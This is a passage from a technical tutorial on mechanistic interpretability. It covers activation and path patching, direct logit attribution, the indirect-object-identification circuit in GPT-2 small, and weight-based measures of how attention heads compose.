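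Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an output is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component that is sufficient in this sense may still depend on earlier ones. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behaviour. Denoising restores the behaviour only when applied to the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of the earlier components. A successful denoising experiment therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, but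 provides little information about the heads before it.

Real heads seldom behave like pure gates. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. On IOI, the two rankings correlated at 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but only at 0.509 with ABC prompts. In GPT-2 medium the correlation fell to 0.15. They attribute the gap to interaction effects, meaning that a head's contribution depends on the state of the other heads. Zhang and Nanda had tested only denoising and left the comparison with noising open, which may be one reason their experiments detected only a minority of the circuit's heads.

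Heimersheim and Nanda's practical advice follows from these differences:

- Start with large units, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then move on to single heads, and only then to the connections between them.
- Keep the difference between the prompts small while exploring, because denoising tends to be too insensitive and noising too sensitive, and a small difference reduces both problems.
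- To confirm a finished circuit, noise everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives.
- After denoising, look at the logits of both names separately. The corrupted run often gives the wrong name a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that name's logit and look like a recovery.

I think a head with a clear effect in only one direction should be investigated further rather than ranked low. If only denoising has an effect, the researcher can look for a substitute by noising other heads together with it. If only noising has an effect, denoising the head together with others may reveal another head that is also required.

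### Patching only part of an output

A head's output may carry several kinds of information, and researchers sometimes try to replace just one of them. They pick a direction v of length 1 and change the activation only along it:

```
patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v
```

Here *a* is the activation on the source prompt and *b* is the activation on the destination prompt. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce the intended answer through a pathway the model does not normally use.

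Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The table shows the result of patching from the input 5 into a run on the input 1.

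| What we patch | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch mixes the first two units, neither of which can change the output when patched alone. Variation in the first unit moves the second away from 0, and the output becomes 5, as it would if the patch had changed the place where the network stores its input.

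Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for the information about which name comes first by training a direction until patching along it changed the answer as intended. They did this at the last token in the layer 8 MLP, which comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had not found that this MLP contributed much. Patching the whole MLP between prompts with opposite name orders increased the logit difference by 8%, so it did not help flip the answer, but patching only the trained direction reduced the difference by 46.7%. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768 and so discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. When Makelov and colleagues removed the discarded part from the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream after the same layer reduced the logit difference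 by 140.7%, which reverses the preference, and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same kind of check.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such findings as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that the check also rejects the right answer. In the small network, they remove the discarded part from the direction of the third unit, patch along the remainder, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they use the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, while the patching formula assumes a length of 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 brings the output back to 5. Doing the same with the misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so we can't use the small network to test whether the check works.

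Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they count as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on another model, they report about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component that consistently removes half of the logit difference is significant even if it rarely flips the answer alone. I find this reasonable for IOI, where several heads share most roles, but it makes the low flip rate hard to interpret as evidence for or against the direction.

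The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. That version (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024) keeps the main claim but adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Both versions present the residual-stream direction as a success because the researchers could connect it to a known mechanism: a direction computed from the name movers' attention scores reduced the logit difference by 111.5%.

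Replacing a head's whole output avoids mixing two unrelated directions inside the head, because the inserted vector is one the head produces on a real prompt. The model can still end up in an abnormal state. In the small network, even the correct patch, on the third unit, gives (1, 0, 5), a combination that no input produces.

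## Tracing which heads feed which, back from the output

Replacing a head's whole output shows how much the answer depends on the head, but not by which route. Head 8.6 might raise the logit of "Mary" directly, or it might change where a later head attends. To find out, researchers work backwards from the answer. They first look for the heads that act on the logits without going through other heads, then for the heads that feed those, and so on towards the input.

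### Direct and indirect effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of replacing a component's output. With M for the measure, as before:

```
total    = M(head replaced, everything after it recomputes) − M(original run)
direct   = M(head replaced, all other components keep their original values) − M(original run)
indirect = M(head keeps its original value, the others take their ablated values) − M(original run)
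```

With these signs, a helpful head has negative effects. In an invented example that shows how the three effects differ, a head h writes 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the other. An MLP adds half of what h writes, a later head p adds the sum of what h and the MLP write, and the logit difference is the sum of what h, the MLP and p write.

| Experiment | h | MLP | p | Logit difference | Change |
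|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Replace h, let the MLP and p recompute (total effect) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Replace h, hold the MLP and p (direct effect) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Keep h, give the MLP and p their ablated values (indirect effect) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Replace h, hold p, let the MLP recompute | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the example is linear. In a real model they usually don't. Wang and colleagues also call the effect in the last row "direct". They count what an MLP passes on as part of the head's direct effect (−3 in the example), while the stricter definition excludes it (−2).

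A head can directly affect the answer's logits only if it writes at the last token position, because the model computes those logits from that position alone. In the IOI sentence, heads that act at the second "John" or earlier can therefore affect the answer only through later heads that carry their information to the last position.

The direct and total effects of one component can differ widely. McGrath and colleagues compared them for each layer of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, using prompts that ask for a fact. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, because later layers changed their output in ways that offset the loss. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disturb the layers that read from it. Ablating early layers had large total effects and almost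 no direct effect, while almost all of the last layers' effect was direct.

### Direct logit attribution

The cheapest estimate of a head's direct effect is direct logit attribution. It takes the vector a head writes at the last position and projects it on the difference between the unembedding vectors of the two names:

```
contribution of a head = (h / σ) · (W_U[Mary] − W_U[John])
```

Here h is the head's output after the linear part of the final layer norm (subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned gains), and σ is the factor by which the layer norm divided the residual stream in that run. The contributions of all heads, all MLPs, the embedding and a constant add up exactly to the model's logit difference. One forward pass gives the contribution of every head. Since a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, we can also calculate how much of its contribution comes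 from "Mary" and how much from "John".

The projection is approximate because it holds σ fixed, although σ depends on the whole residual stream and would change if the head were missing. For example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (4, 3), and the logit difference is the first number divided by σ, the root mean square of both. Then σ is 3.54 and the logit difference is 1.13. The projection gives a contribution of zero for a component that wrote only the 3, but removing that component lowers σ to 2.83 and raises the logit difference to 1.41. One head among 144 usually makes up a much smaller part of the stream, so the error is smaller, but it can matter for a head that writes a very long vector.

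McGrath and colleagues show that with σ held fixed, the projection equals the direct effect of zero ablation apart from the sign. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) leaves out the final norm's derivative in a similar score and calls this an approximation. It argues that in the newer models it studies, the omitted term is close to a common rescaling at each step, and checks this with a learned correction to the unembedding. Wang and colleagues ignored the layer norm in their projections because the more careful versions they tried were complicated and gave similar results. Ignoring the norm makes little difference when ranking heads on a single prompt, since all contributions share the same σ. It matters more when averaging over many prompts, because prompts with a large σ then count for too much.

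A head's direct contribution can also change when other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), head 10.6 of GPT-2 small contributed 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. A low score therefore doesn't show that a head can't produce the answer.

### The path patching algorithm

Logit attribution cannot show whether one head feeds another. For this, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. The head under test is the sender. The receiver is the query, key or value input of one or more later heads, or the final residual stream if the question is about the logits. Each test takes four forward passes:

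1. Run the model on a new prompt and cache the output of every head. For IOI, this is the matching ABC prompt.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and cache the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its cached output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its cached output from the original prompt. Let the MLPs and layer norms recompute. Save the value the receiver would now take.
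4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Insert the saved value at the receiver and let everything after it recompute, including the attention heads. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Suppose the sender is 7.3 and the receiver is the query of 9.9. In the third pass, the altered output of 7.3 enters the residual stream, the MLPs of layers 7 and 8 respond to it, and 9.9 computes a new query from the result. The outputs of the heads in layer 8 don't change, so a route such as 7.3 → 8.6 → 9.9 cannot contribute. In the fourth pass, only the query of 9.9 is altered at first. This changes the head's attention pattern, which changes its output and the output of everything that reads from it. The drop in the logit difference measures how much this one connection affects the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the drop over more than 200 pairs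 of prompts.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, no head comes after it, so the fourth pass only applies the final layer norm and the unembedding. The method then differs from direct logit attribution in that it replaces the sender's output with a realistic value from another prompt instead of removing it, recomputes the layer norm, and lets the MLPs respond.

Freezing the other heads separates a head's own influence from its influence through them. Wang and colleagues restricted their circuit to attention heads because only heads move information between token positions, which IOI requires. But an MLP can still transform what one head writes before the next head reads it. If the MLPs were frozen too, the results would miss this influence, and a head that works only through an MLP would look irrelevant. Letting the MLPs recompute includes the influence but attributes it to the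 connection between the two heads, so the experiment cannot show whether an MLP was needed, or which one.

Barez and colleagues define path patching differently, as replacing the activation along a single edge between any two components, so an MLP can itself be a sender or receiver. They subtract the patched result from the original, so a helpful edge has a positive score. Scores from the two conventions are hard to compare.

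### Claims about many paths at once

Wang and colleagues change one connection and look for a large effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends this to test a whole hypothesis, which lists the paths from input to output that are important for the behaviour. The test feeds a second prompt into all the other paths and checks whether the output stays the same.

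To give different paths different inputs, they copy every part of the model that several later parts read from. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and skip connections:

```
G(x) = f1( f0(x) + x ) + f0(x) + x
```

The input appears four times, once for each path. With a separate copy for each, this becomes

```
G(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

Let f0 double its input and f1 square its input, and let x be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. The network then returns 12 on the original prompt and 0 on the second. Suppose someone claims that f1 does not use the output of f0. We test this by setting only x3 to 0. The output falls to 4, so the claim misses an effect of 8. Dividing by the effect of changing every path gives a score:

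```
proportion explained = 1 − (average effect of patching the "unimportant" paths)
                           / (average effect of patching all paths)
```

Here the score is 1 − 8/12, or 33%. It can fall below zero if patching the supposedly unimportant paths does more damage than patching everything.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute value of the change on each prompt before averaging. Wang and colleagues average the logit difference over prompts first, so a path that helps on some prompts and hurts on others may look unimportant.

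A test of induction heads shows what tracing the connections between heads adds to a list of heads. The test used a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, in which heads 1.5 and 1.6 are induction heads and head 0.0 is a previous-token head. In the simplest account, an induction head's query comes from the current token, its key from a previous-token head at the position it attends to, and its value from the token at that position. The test scored these claims on ordinary web text, on a scale where 0% means ignoring the induction heads altogether. The claim about values explained 64.1%, the claim about queries 48.7% and the claim about keys about 53%, but all three together explained only 28.2%.

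They then added routes one group at a time. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position, so the induction heads can read a token through them as well as directly from the embedding. Including these routes raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches on several preceding tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. Finally, head 1.5 also attends to words that tend to recur in a text, whatever comes before them, and including the routes for this raised the score to 73.5%. The simplest account had the right heads and a real mechanism but left most of the heads' effect unexplained.

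A high score shows that the listed paths suffice on the tested prompts, but the list may still be incomplete. If the model takes a majority vote among several identical heads, a hypothesis that includes just over half of them scores 100%.

### The IOI circuit, step by step

Wang and colleagues repeated path patching four times, moving to earlier positions in the sentence. S1+1 is the token after the first "John".

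| Receiver | Senders act at | Heads with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | END | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 (helping); 10.7, 11.10 (opposing) |
| Queries of the name movers | END | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| Keys of the S-inhibition heads | S2 | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Keys of the induction heads | S1+1 | 2.2, 4.11 |

**From the logits to the name movers.** The first search patched the path from each head to the logits at the last token. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching in the ABC output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally support the right answer. Patching in the ABC output of 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, so these two normally oppose the right answer. The first three were named "name movers" and the other two "negative name movers", based on attention patterns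 and copying tests. *MURANO* (2026) used a simpler experiment, patching each head's whole output at the last token, and found that the same five heads had the most extreme effects in the two directions.

**From the name movers to the S-inhibition heads.** The next question is why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". An earlier head could influence them through their values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set aside the values because the name movers' OV matrices seemed to copy whatever name is at the attended position. They set aside the keys because the indirect object comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information. In fact, the keys at the first "Mary" and the first "John" cannot depend on which name is repeated later, since each position in GPT-2 receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The query is computed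 at the last token, so it can depend on which name was repeated.

Wang and colleagues found four heads by path patching to the queries. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore normally suppress attention to the subject, which is why they are called "S-inhibition" heads. *MURANO* confirmed this for two of the three name movers.

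**From the S-inhibition heads to the second "John".** The S-inhibition heads attend mostly from the last token to the second "John", but their output also contains information about the position of the first "John", which they hardly attend to. Other heads must have written this information at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read it through their values. For this step, Wang and colleagues did patch all three inputs. Patching the values had the strongest effect, patching the keys had a weaker one, and patching the queries had no significant effect.

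Two of the four heads found through the values, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. Tracing through the keys added three heads with less regular attention patterns: 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three strengthen the signal by making the S-inhibition heads attend more to the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also had an effect through the keys, but in the opposite direction. So a head can help through one input of a receiver and hurt through another, and an experiment on its whole output would show only the net effect.

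**From the induction heads to the previous-token heads.** For the last step, earlier work suggested testing the induction heads' keys. An induction head can find the token after an earlier "John" only if another head has already marked that token as coming after "John". This mark has to be in the key because the induction head matches its query against it. Wang and colleagues used path patching to the keys at S1+1 and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token. Other researchers had described an induction mechanism in GPT-2 that works through the queries, so Wang and colleagues also patched the induction heads' queries, but they found no significant effect.

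Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, applied the procedure to a larger model, GPT-2 medium, again with MLPs recomputing, and found heads of all the main kinds. However, one negative mover, head 19.1, behaved differently from those in GPT-2 small. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right answer, but 19.1 attends only to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", which favours the right answer. It had the largest direct effect of any head. The sign of a head's direct effect on the logit difference is therefore not enough to classify it, since raising the right name's logit and lowering the wrong name's both increase the difference.

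### The position signal and the token signal

Patching with narrowly changed prompts, described above, separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads. The stronger, the position signal, makes the name movers avoid attending to the place where the subject first appeared, whatever name is there. The token signal makes them avoid attending to the subject's name wherever it appears. When Wang and colleagues inverted both signals, the logit difference fell to −3.16, and the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it.

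To find where the position signal comes from, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads. Outputs from prompts with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads the same way caused. Outputs from prompts with a different subject in the same places produced less than 8%. The two groups of heads at the second "John" therefore supply nearly all of the position signal and very little of the token signal. This fits their attention patterns, which depend on where the name first appeared. The token signal must come from elsewhere, most likely from the second "John" itself, since the S-inhibition heads attend to that position and could read the name there directly.

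Wang and colleagues could not determine what the position signal consists of. A longer introduction before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (3.56 before patching, 3.57 after), so they ruled out absolute position and guessed that the signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of the subject.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a different answer by applying a sparse autoencoder to the attention output of layer 5. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. They removed one direction at a time. Three clearly mattered for IOI, and all three were active on a repeated name that had earlier stood just before or just after the word "and". If John is the repeated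 name in "Mary and John", the signal would be that the repeated name is the one after "and".

They then tested this without the autoencoder, by patching the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention of the subject. One set of prompts had new names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zero-ablating these outputs. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%. Zero ablation is a crude baseline and may distort both percentages, but distance does not easily explain the gap between them, because only the first set changed it. Since the model still kept 43%, something besides the word "and" may also matter. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the names with "and", so their prompts could not have separated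 the two explanations.

The division into two signals has since become a test case for other methods. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats position and token as two variables of a causal model and tests every subset of the four S-inhibition heads as a match for each variable.

### Gaps in the tracing

Wang and colleagues chose the heads at each step by judgement, plotting the effects and keeping the heads that stood out. They give a threshold (2%) only for the backup name movers, which they found by path patching after knocking out the name movers, and they call it arbitrary. When a head narrowly misses being included, the circuit also omits anything that works only through that head, because the search never treats an excluded head as a receiver.

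Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, which also speeds up path patching by pruning heads first, use an explicit rule. With x for the effect of one sender, a head enters the circuit if

```
|x| − |mean effect| > K · (standard deviation of all effects)
```

and if at least one sender for that receiver also exceeds a minimum effect. The rule gets stricter for earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, the addition to K is 0.17 for layer 11 and 0.58 for layer 1, so that distant heads need stronger evidence. Anyone can repeat such a search and get the same circuit, which is a real improvement. But the settings are still a choice. Andersen and colleagues tried several values of K and of the minimum effect, and kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 75% of the performance.

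The searches also patched one sender at a time, which can miss redundant heads, as can any noising of single heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that scores for single components need not predict the effect of patching them together. For example, most of the backup name movers had little direct effect until the name movers were removed. Path patching also ignores interactions within a group. Later name movers respond to earlier ones, but stay frozen in the third pass. Wang and colleagues therefore used ordinary patching on all four S-inhibition heads together when they measured the two signals.

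The circuit contains no MLPs, although its connections may depend on them. When a duplicate-token head in layer 0 influences the values of an S-inhibition head in layer 7, the change can pass through seven MLPs. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any single MLP after the first had no large effect, but the model fails the task when all of them are knocked out together. The path patching experiments do not show what these MLPs contribute or at which position.

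They did not patch every route. They inferred from other evidence that the name movers' keys and values were irrelevant, and did not test this in the search. They report no search for the heads that feed the negative name movers. They traced what the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John", but say they do not understand why these heads attend to that position.

Wang and colleagues also list checks they left out for lack of time. For the duplicate-token heads, they would have examined whether the QK matrix gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, and whether the OV matrix copies positional information. For the induction heads, they would have checked the weights for the copying and K-composition that path patching had suggested, as Elhage and colleagues did in smaller models.

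## Measuring composition from the weights

Researchers can check from the weights whether one head feeds another by multiplying matrices of the two heads and measuring how much of the earlier head's output lies in directions the later head reads. This requires no prompts or forward passes, so it can cover every pair of heads in a model. The result is a property of the model in general, so researchers still have to find out whether a given behaviour uses the connection.

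### How a later head reads an earlier one

Suppose an earlier head h adds a vector w_i to the residual stream at each position i, and write x_i for the rest of the stream there. A later head g reads the sum of the two. Before scaling and softmax, its attention score from position i to position j is

```
(x_i + w_i)ᵀ W_QK (x_j + w_j) =   x_iᵀ W_QK x_j     (no composition)
                                + w_iᵀ W_QK x_j     (Q-composition)
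                                + x_iᵀ W_QK w_j     (K-composition)
                                + w_iᵀ W_QK w_j     (both)
```

Q-composition changes the query at the position g writes to, and K-composition changes the keys at the positions g can attend to. Both affect g's attention scores and therefore where it attends. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers through Q-composition, and the previous-token heads affect the induction heads through K-composition.

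V-composition leaves the attention pattern of g alone and changes what g moves. At position j, h has written the sum over k of A^h_jk · W_OV^h x_k. When g attends to j, it passes this on, and its output at position i contains

```
Σ_k (A^g A^h)_ik · W_OV^g W_OV^h x_k
```

This has the same form as the output of a single head with the attention pattern A^g A^h and the OV matrix W_OV^g W_OV^h, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. If h and g both attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do so. Q- and K-composition do not produce a virtual head, because the earlier head's output passes through the later head's softmax.

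The number of virtual heads grows quickly with depth. GPT-2 small has one for each of its 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and longer chains of heads add more.

### Expanding a two-layer model into paths

In a model with two layers of 12 heads and no MLPs, we can multiply out the whole computation. Let e_k be the embedding of the token at position k and W_U the unembedding matrix. If we ignore layer normalisation, the logits at position i are

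```
  W_U e_i                                             1 direct path
+ Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik · W_U W_OV^h e_k                     24 paths through one head
+ Σ_g Σ_h Σ_k (A^g A^h)_ik · W_U W_OV^g W_OV^h e_k    144 paths through two heads
```

Each of the 169 terms starts at a token and ends at the logits. The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one head raises or lowers the logits of certain tokens according to what the head attends to. Q- and K-composition don't appear as separate terms because they act inside the second layer's attention patterns.

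Elhage and colleagues also used the expansion to ablate all paths longer than a chosen length, although no single activation in the model corresponds to such a path:

1. Run the model and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns fixed. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream instead. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in the previous run. Now the paths through one head count as well. Record the loss.
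4. Repeat. Each run admits chains that are one head longer, and the drop in loss is their contribution.

In the two-layer model, the 144 virtual heads together contributed little. This shows only that V-composition was unimportant in that model, since the fixed attention patterns already include the effects of Q- and K-composition.

### Deriving the induction head

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To do this, it needs the key at each position to contain information about the token before that position. A first-layer head reads only the embeddings, so its keys lack this information.

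A previous-token head p in the first layer solves the problem. At position j it writes W_OV^p e_(j−1), a transformed copy of the token one position back. In the attention score of a second-layer head, the K-composition term becomes

```
e_iᵀ · W_QK W_OV^p · e_(j−1)
```

If the matrix W_QK W_OV^p gives a high value when the embeddings on its two sides belong to the same token, the score is high wherever the token before j equals the token at i. Suppose the text so far is "green tea and green" and the matching term is 5 for equal tokens and 0 otherwise:

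| Position | Token | Token copied there by p | Matching term with "green" | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | tea | green | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | and | tea | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | green | and | 0 | 0.007 |

The head attends to "tea", and if its OV matrix copies, it raises the logit of "tea" as the next token. When the current token has not occurred earlier, the induction heads in this model attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing. The derivation doesn't depend on which tokens usually follow one another, so the heads should also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, and they do.

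For the mechanism to work, W_QK W_OV^p has to match equal tokens and the OV matrix has to copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both requirements by expressing the matrices in terms of tokens and examining their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens maps to a positive multiple of itself, which is roughly what matching and copying need. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. The test was not circular, because they had selected these heads for their large K-composition, and a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

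Models such as GPT-2 that add position embeddings to the residual stream can also form induction heads without relying on K-composition, so a weak K-composition term alone does not rule one out.

### The three scores and a corrected figure

To find such connections without a hypothesis about a particular pair, Elhage and colleagues compute a score for each kind of composition:

```
Q:  ‖W_QK^gᵀ W_OV^h‖ / (‖W_QK^g‖ · ‖W_OV^h‖)
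K:  ‖W_QK^g W_OV^h‖  / (‖W_QK^g‖ · ‖W_OV^h‖)
V:  ‖W_OV^g W_OV^h‖  / (‖W_OV^g‖ · ‖W_OV^h‖)
```

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if h writes only in directions that g does not read. Multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change the score.

Two unrelated heads still overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. If we rotate one matrix at random relative to the other, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. With 768 dimensions, the baseline is about √(1/768), or 0.036.

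The first version of their figure for the two-layer model showed K-composition but no significant Q- or V-composition. A single first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, fed into the keys of several second-layer heads, which turned out to be the induction heads. Most heads appeared not to compose at all.

They later found a bug in the library behind the figure. The matrices are large but have low rank, so the library multiplied their factors in a cheaper order. Reordering AB to BA preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues but not the Frobenius norm. For example, with

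```
A = [0 1]     B = [1 0]
    [0 0]         [0 0]
```

AB is zero, while BA has norm 1. The quantity computed by mistake responded strongly to the kind of matching an induction head needs and filtered out most other composition. In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The model therefore contains more composition than it had seemed to. The induction mechanism still holds, but the claim that only one first-layer head feeds the second layer is wrong.

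Anyone who implements the score can avoid both the bug and the large matrices. With M = W_K^g W_O^h, the squared numerator for K-composition equals

```
trace( Mᵀ · W_Q^g W_Q^gᵀ · M · W_V^h W_V^hᵀ )
```

and each of the four factors is only 64 by 64.

### Strong directions and the projection kernel

A head usually writes much more strongly in some directions than in others, and the composition score depends mostly on the strong ones. Take a residual stream with three dimensions and an earlier head whose OV matrix is diag(10, 1, 0). It writes strongly in the first direction, weakly in the second and not at all in the third. Two later heads each read two directions equally well, and each shares exactly one direction with the earlier head:

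| Matrix of the later head | Shared direction | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 0, 1) | first | 0.70 | 1 |
| diag(0, 1, 1) | second | 0.07 | 1 |

The scores differ by a factor of ten because the shared directions differ in strength by that factor.

The last column is an alternative from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. It measures how far two subspaces overlap, whatever the strengths. For Q-composition, one subspace consists of all directions the earlier head can write to (the columns of W_O), and the other of all directions the later head's query can read (the rows of W_Q). Find the pair of directions, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. Then find the closest pair among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on.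 The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines of these angles:

```
PK = Σ_i cos² θ_i = ‖Uᵀ U′‖²
```

Here the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. For heads of GPT-2 small, the value ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces. Two random subspaces would score about 5.33 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Scores for real pairs of weight matrices vary more than this, even where the overlap looks nearly random, and Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in using the random distribution for significance tests.

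They also object that the composition score can change markedly under preprocessing that simplifies the weights without changing the model's output. Matrix norms vary with depth as well. In GPT-2 small, QK norms start large and shrink, while OV norms grow. Dividing by the norms does not fully remove their influence, since pairs with larger norms tend to get lower V-composition scores (rank correlation −0.386).

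The projection kernel recovers some of the known connections between the IOI heads. Its 20 highest scores for queries include the links from S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6. For keys, previous-token heads such as 4.11 score highly with induction heads. For values, almost none of the top pairs link two heads with known roles. Wang and colleagues found by path patching that duplicate-token and induction heads feed the keys of the S-inhibition heads, but these connections are missing even from the top 30.

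To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs by each score and checked how early heads with a known role appeared in the ranking. They counted 36 such heads, which included the published classes and further previous-token and induction heads that they added. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking would get roughly 0.25, since 36 of the 144 heads count as hits.

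| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Linear CKA (a general similarity measure) | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |
| Procrustes similarity (another) | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 | 0.342 |
| Composition score using W_O and only one input matrix | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

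The ordinary composition score is barely better than chance on average. The projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys, but not for values. It also had the best mean in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. But a measure scores well on this test simply by ranking pairs that contain labelled heads near the top, whether or not the two heads in a pair are known to interact. The test is therefore weaker evidence about connections than about heads.

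Yamagiwa and colleagues also report that the two measures agree well over all pairs (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89) but hardly at all among pairs in the top 3% of either measure (−0.25 to 0.19). Part of that drop would occur with any two imperfectly correlated measures, because a pair can qualify by scoring highly on just one of them.

A measure of how much one head changes another should account for strength. If the earlier head's strengths were 10 and 0.001 instead of 10 and 1, the projection kernel would still be 1 for both later heads, although the weaker connection could hardly affect anything. The kernel is therefore better for finding possible connections than for ranking their effects.

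A connection's effect depends on both its strength in the weights and how much of the head's actual input lies along the direction it reads. The Frobenius norm weights all input directions equally, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. In the example, if the input were typically 100 times larger along the second direction than along the first, the "weak" connection would carry ten times the signal of the "strong" one. To account for this, a researcher can weight the matrices by the covariance C of the head's input on chosen prompts, replacing W_OV with W_OV C^½, but then the score no longer comes from the weights alone.

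### Splitting a head into components

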